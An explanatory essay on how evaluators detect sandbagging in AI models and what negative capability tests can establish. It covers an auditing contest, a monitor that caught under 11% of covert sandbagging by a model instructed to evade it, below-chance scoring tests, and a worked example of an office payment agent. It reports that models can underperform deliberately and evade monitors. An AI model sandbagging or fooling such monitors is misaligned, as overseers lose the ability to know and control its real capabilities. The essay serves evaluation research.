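Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest to test whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can be detected. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal signals. The second team judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and it named one of the two sandbaggers as the only model it would be confident deploying.

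One of the honest models was a small, weak model that the first team had made to look larger. The second team expected more of it and mistook its real limits for deliberate failure. Sandbagging is therefore a risky explanation, because evaluators can attribute any genuine inability to it.

The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It found one sandbagger by training it on a single correct answer, which sharply raised the model's scores, but the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised the other sandbagger's score on hacking puzzles by 35 percentage points, but the team had no time to try it. That rise would have overstated how much the model was holding back, which was only 13 points. The same training also raised an honest model's score on a science test by 10 points.

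Training was thus better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That is enough for someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because the score after training shows this whether or not the model was sandbagging before. But the method was tried on only two sandbagging models, and although it worked on both, that result is compatible with it failing on up to 78% of such models. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models that underperform because of their own goals may be harder to elicit than models trained to underperform. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have already produced models that resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

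Another approach is to have a second model read the first one's written reasoning. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag and avoid detection, a monitor designed to catch sandbagging flagged fewer than 11% of the affected answers on the dangerous-knowledge questions, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. These tests measured the model's ability to sandbag covertly and don't show that it does so unprompted.

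Doctors who suspect a patient of faking memory loss can test whether the patient scores worse than guessing would. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right. They would score 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 tries, so a person with that score almost certainly knew many of the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour options in a particular position instead of avoiding the correct ones, so the test can miss deliberate underperformance. It may still detect it in other models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.5% when told to answer badly, well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

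If the office agent fails to pay a test invoice, the company should look for a refusal, a missing attachment or a badly formatted date before considering sandbagging. Those problems are easy to check for, and if the agent pays the invoice once the problem is fixed, there is no need to suspect sandbagging.

### When the direct test also finds nothing

Neither failing every direct test of a capability nor never using it proves that an agent is unable to use it, but failing every test is much stronger evidence of inability.

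If an agent that can pay succeeds on 90% of attempts when told to pay, it has a 0.1% chance of failing three independent attempts in a row. An agent that can't pay is certain to fail all three, so three failures are 1,000 times as likely if the agent can't pay as if it can. A month without unprompted payments does not help distinguish inability from unwillingness.

The figure of 1,000 to 1 assumes a sound test. Let u be the chance that some flaw, such as an unclear instruction, makes even a capable agent fail every time. Then:

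P(no success in k attempts, if capable) = u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^k

With u at 10%, three failures favour inability by only about 10 to 1. A hundred failures give about the same ratio, because repeating the test shrinks the second term but doesn't change u. After the first few attempts, the company learns more by improving the test than by repeating it.

An evaluator can estimate u by checking whether the test detects known capabilities. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a similar check for tests of whether a model is well behaved. Researchers plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the tests catch it. Redwood also suggests checking whether the model under test can fool the tests, and argues that neither kind of evidence is strong at present. For the office agent, the company could run its test on 20 agents from other suppliers that are known to pay bills. If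 all 20 succeed and are comparable to the office agent, u is at most 14% with 95% confidence, and failure by the office agent would favour inability by at least about 7 to 1.

#### What a negative result takes for granted

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions developers make when they conclude that a model is safe because it failed a test. Barnett and Thiergart are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The first assumption for existing models is coverage, meaning that the evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm.

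The test task also has to represent the real one. Evaluators can't have a model carry out an actual attack, so they use a substitute. Failure at the substitute is evidence of inability only if anyone who could do the real task could also do the substitute. The office company would break this rule if it tested its agent on scanned foreign invoices and concluded that the agent couldn't pay a domestic bill sent as plain text.

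Testing a capability directly requires adequate elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify assuming that elicitation is adequate when the concern is misuse by outsiders, because evaluators can have better access than any outsider, including versions without safety training and permission to train the model further. They see no way at present to justify the assumption for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, because evaluators would need to find the true limit of what the model can do, and the model might be underperforming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* similarly concludes that established methods can't give high confidence about a model's worst-case risks.

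Finally, later gains in capability have to be limited. In METR's 2024 figures, the raw GPT-4 had a success rate of 5%, and later training and better software raised it to 38%. METR therefore suggests a safety margin, so that a developer acts before a model reaches a dangerous level. It is hard to say how wide the margin should be. Barnett and Thiergart point out that forecasting future models also requires evaluators to know which abilities come before the dangerous ones, to test often enough to catch them, and to track everything that makes models better. They doubt that anybody can currently justify the claim that they meet all these requirements.

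They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, with reasons, for outside experts to review, and halt development if the reasons are inadequate. The second part is much more demanding. They say developers could not justify several of the assumptions in 2024, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have had to stop a lot of work at once. Publishing the assumptions is useful even without that rule, because readers can see what a negative result depends on.

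#### How a developer's framework uses these results

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, and each level requires particular safeguards. To decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached a level, OpenAI tried various prompts and harnesses where relevant. It reports that the results are a lower bound on what the model can do. More prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal greater capability.

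A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability, so it can establish that the model has reached a threshold but not that it falls short of one. Three of four biology tests came out above OpenAI's marks for the "High" level, and OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution. It also decided that the model need not count as "Critical", the next level up, because its scores on four other tests stayed below the marks. That second conclusion needs an upper bound. Counting refusals as correct answers corrects for refusals, but not for a weak harness or too little training. OpenAI's conclusion may well be correct, but it assumes that better elicitation would not have raised the scores to the marks, and Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend assumptions of this kind.

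### What a successful test leaves open

Suppose the office agent pays all 20 test invoices when told to. The company now knows that it can pay, and the month's record shows that it seldom or never does so unprompted. The test does not cancel the record. How much harm the company should expect from unwanted payments depends on both:

expected loss = occasions × rate of use × average loss per use

With 60 occasions a month and a rate of at most 4.9%, the agent would make at most about three unprompted payments a month. If each costs the company $500 on average, the expected loss is at most about $1,500 a month. If the company looked only at the successful test and assumed that the agent would pay whenever it could, it would estimate a monthly loss of $30,000 and might needlessly give up a useful assistant.

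IAPS likewise argues that as more advanced models show dangerous capabilities, whether a model would use a capability matters as much as whether it can. Records of ordinary use are valuable for judging what a model would do because they come from real work, and an agent may behave differently in a test. They can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

The low rate of unprompted payments in the month's record offers little protection against someone who tells the agent to pay, because the direct test showed that it pays when told to. The office agent reads email from outside the company, so anyone who knows its address can try this. The company should base the spending limit on what the agent managed in the test, and use the month's record to decide how closely to watch it.
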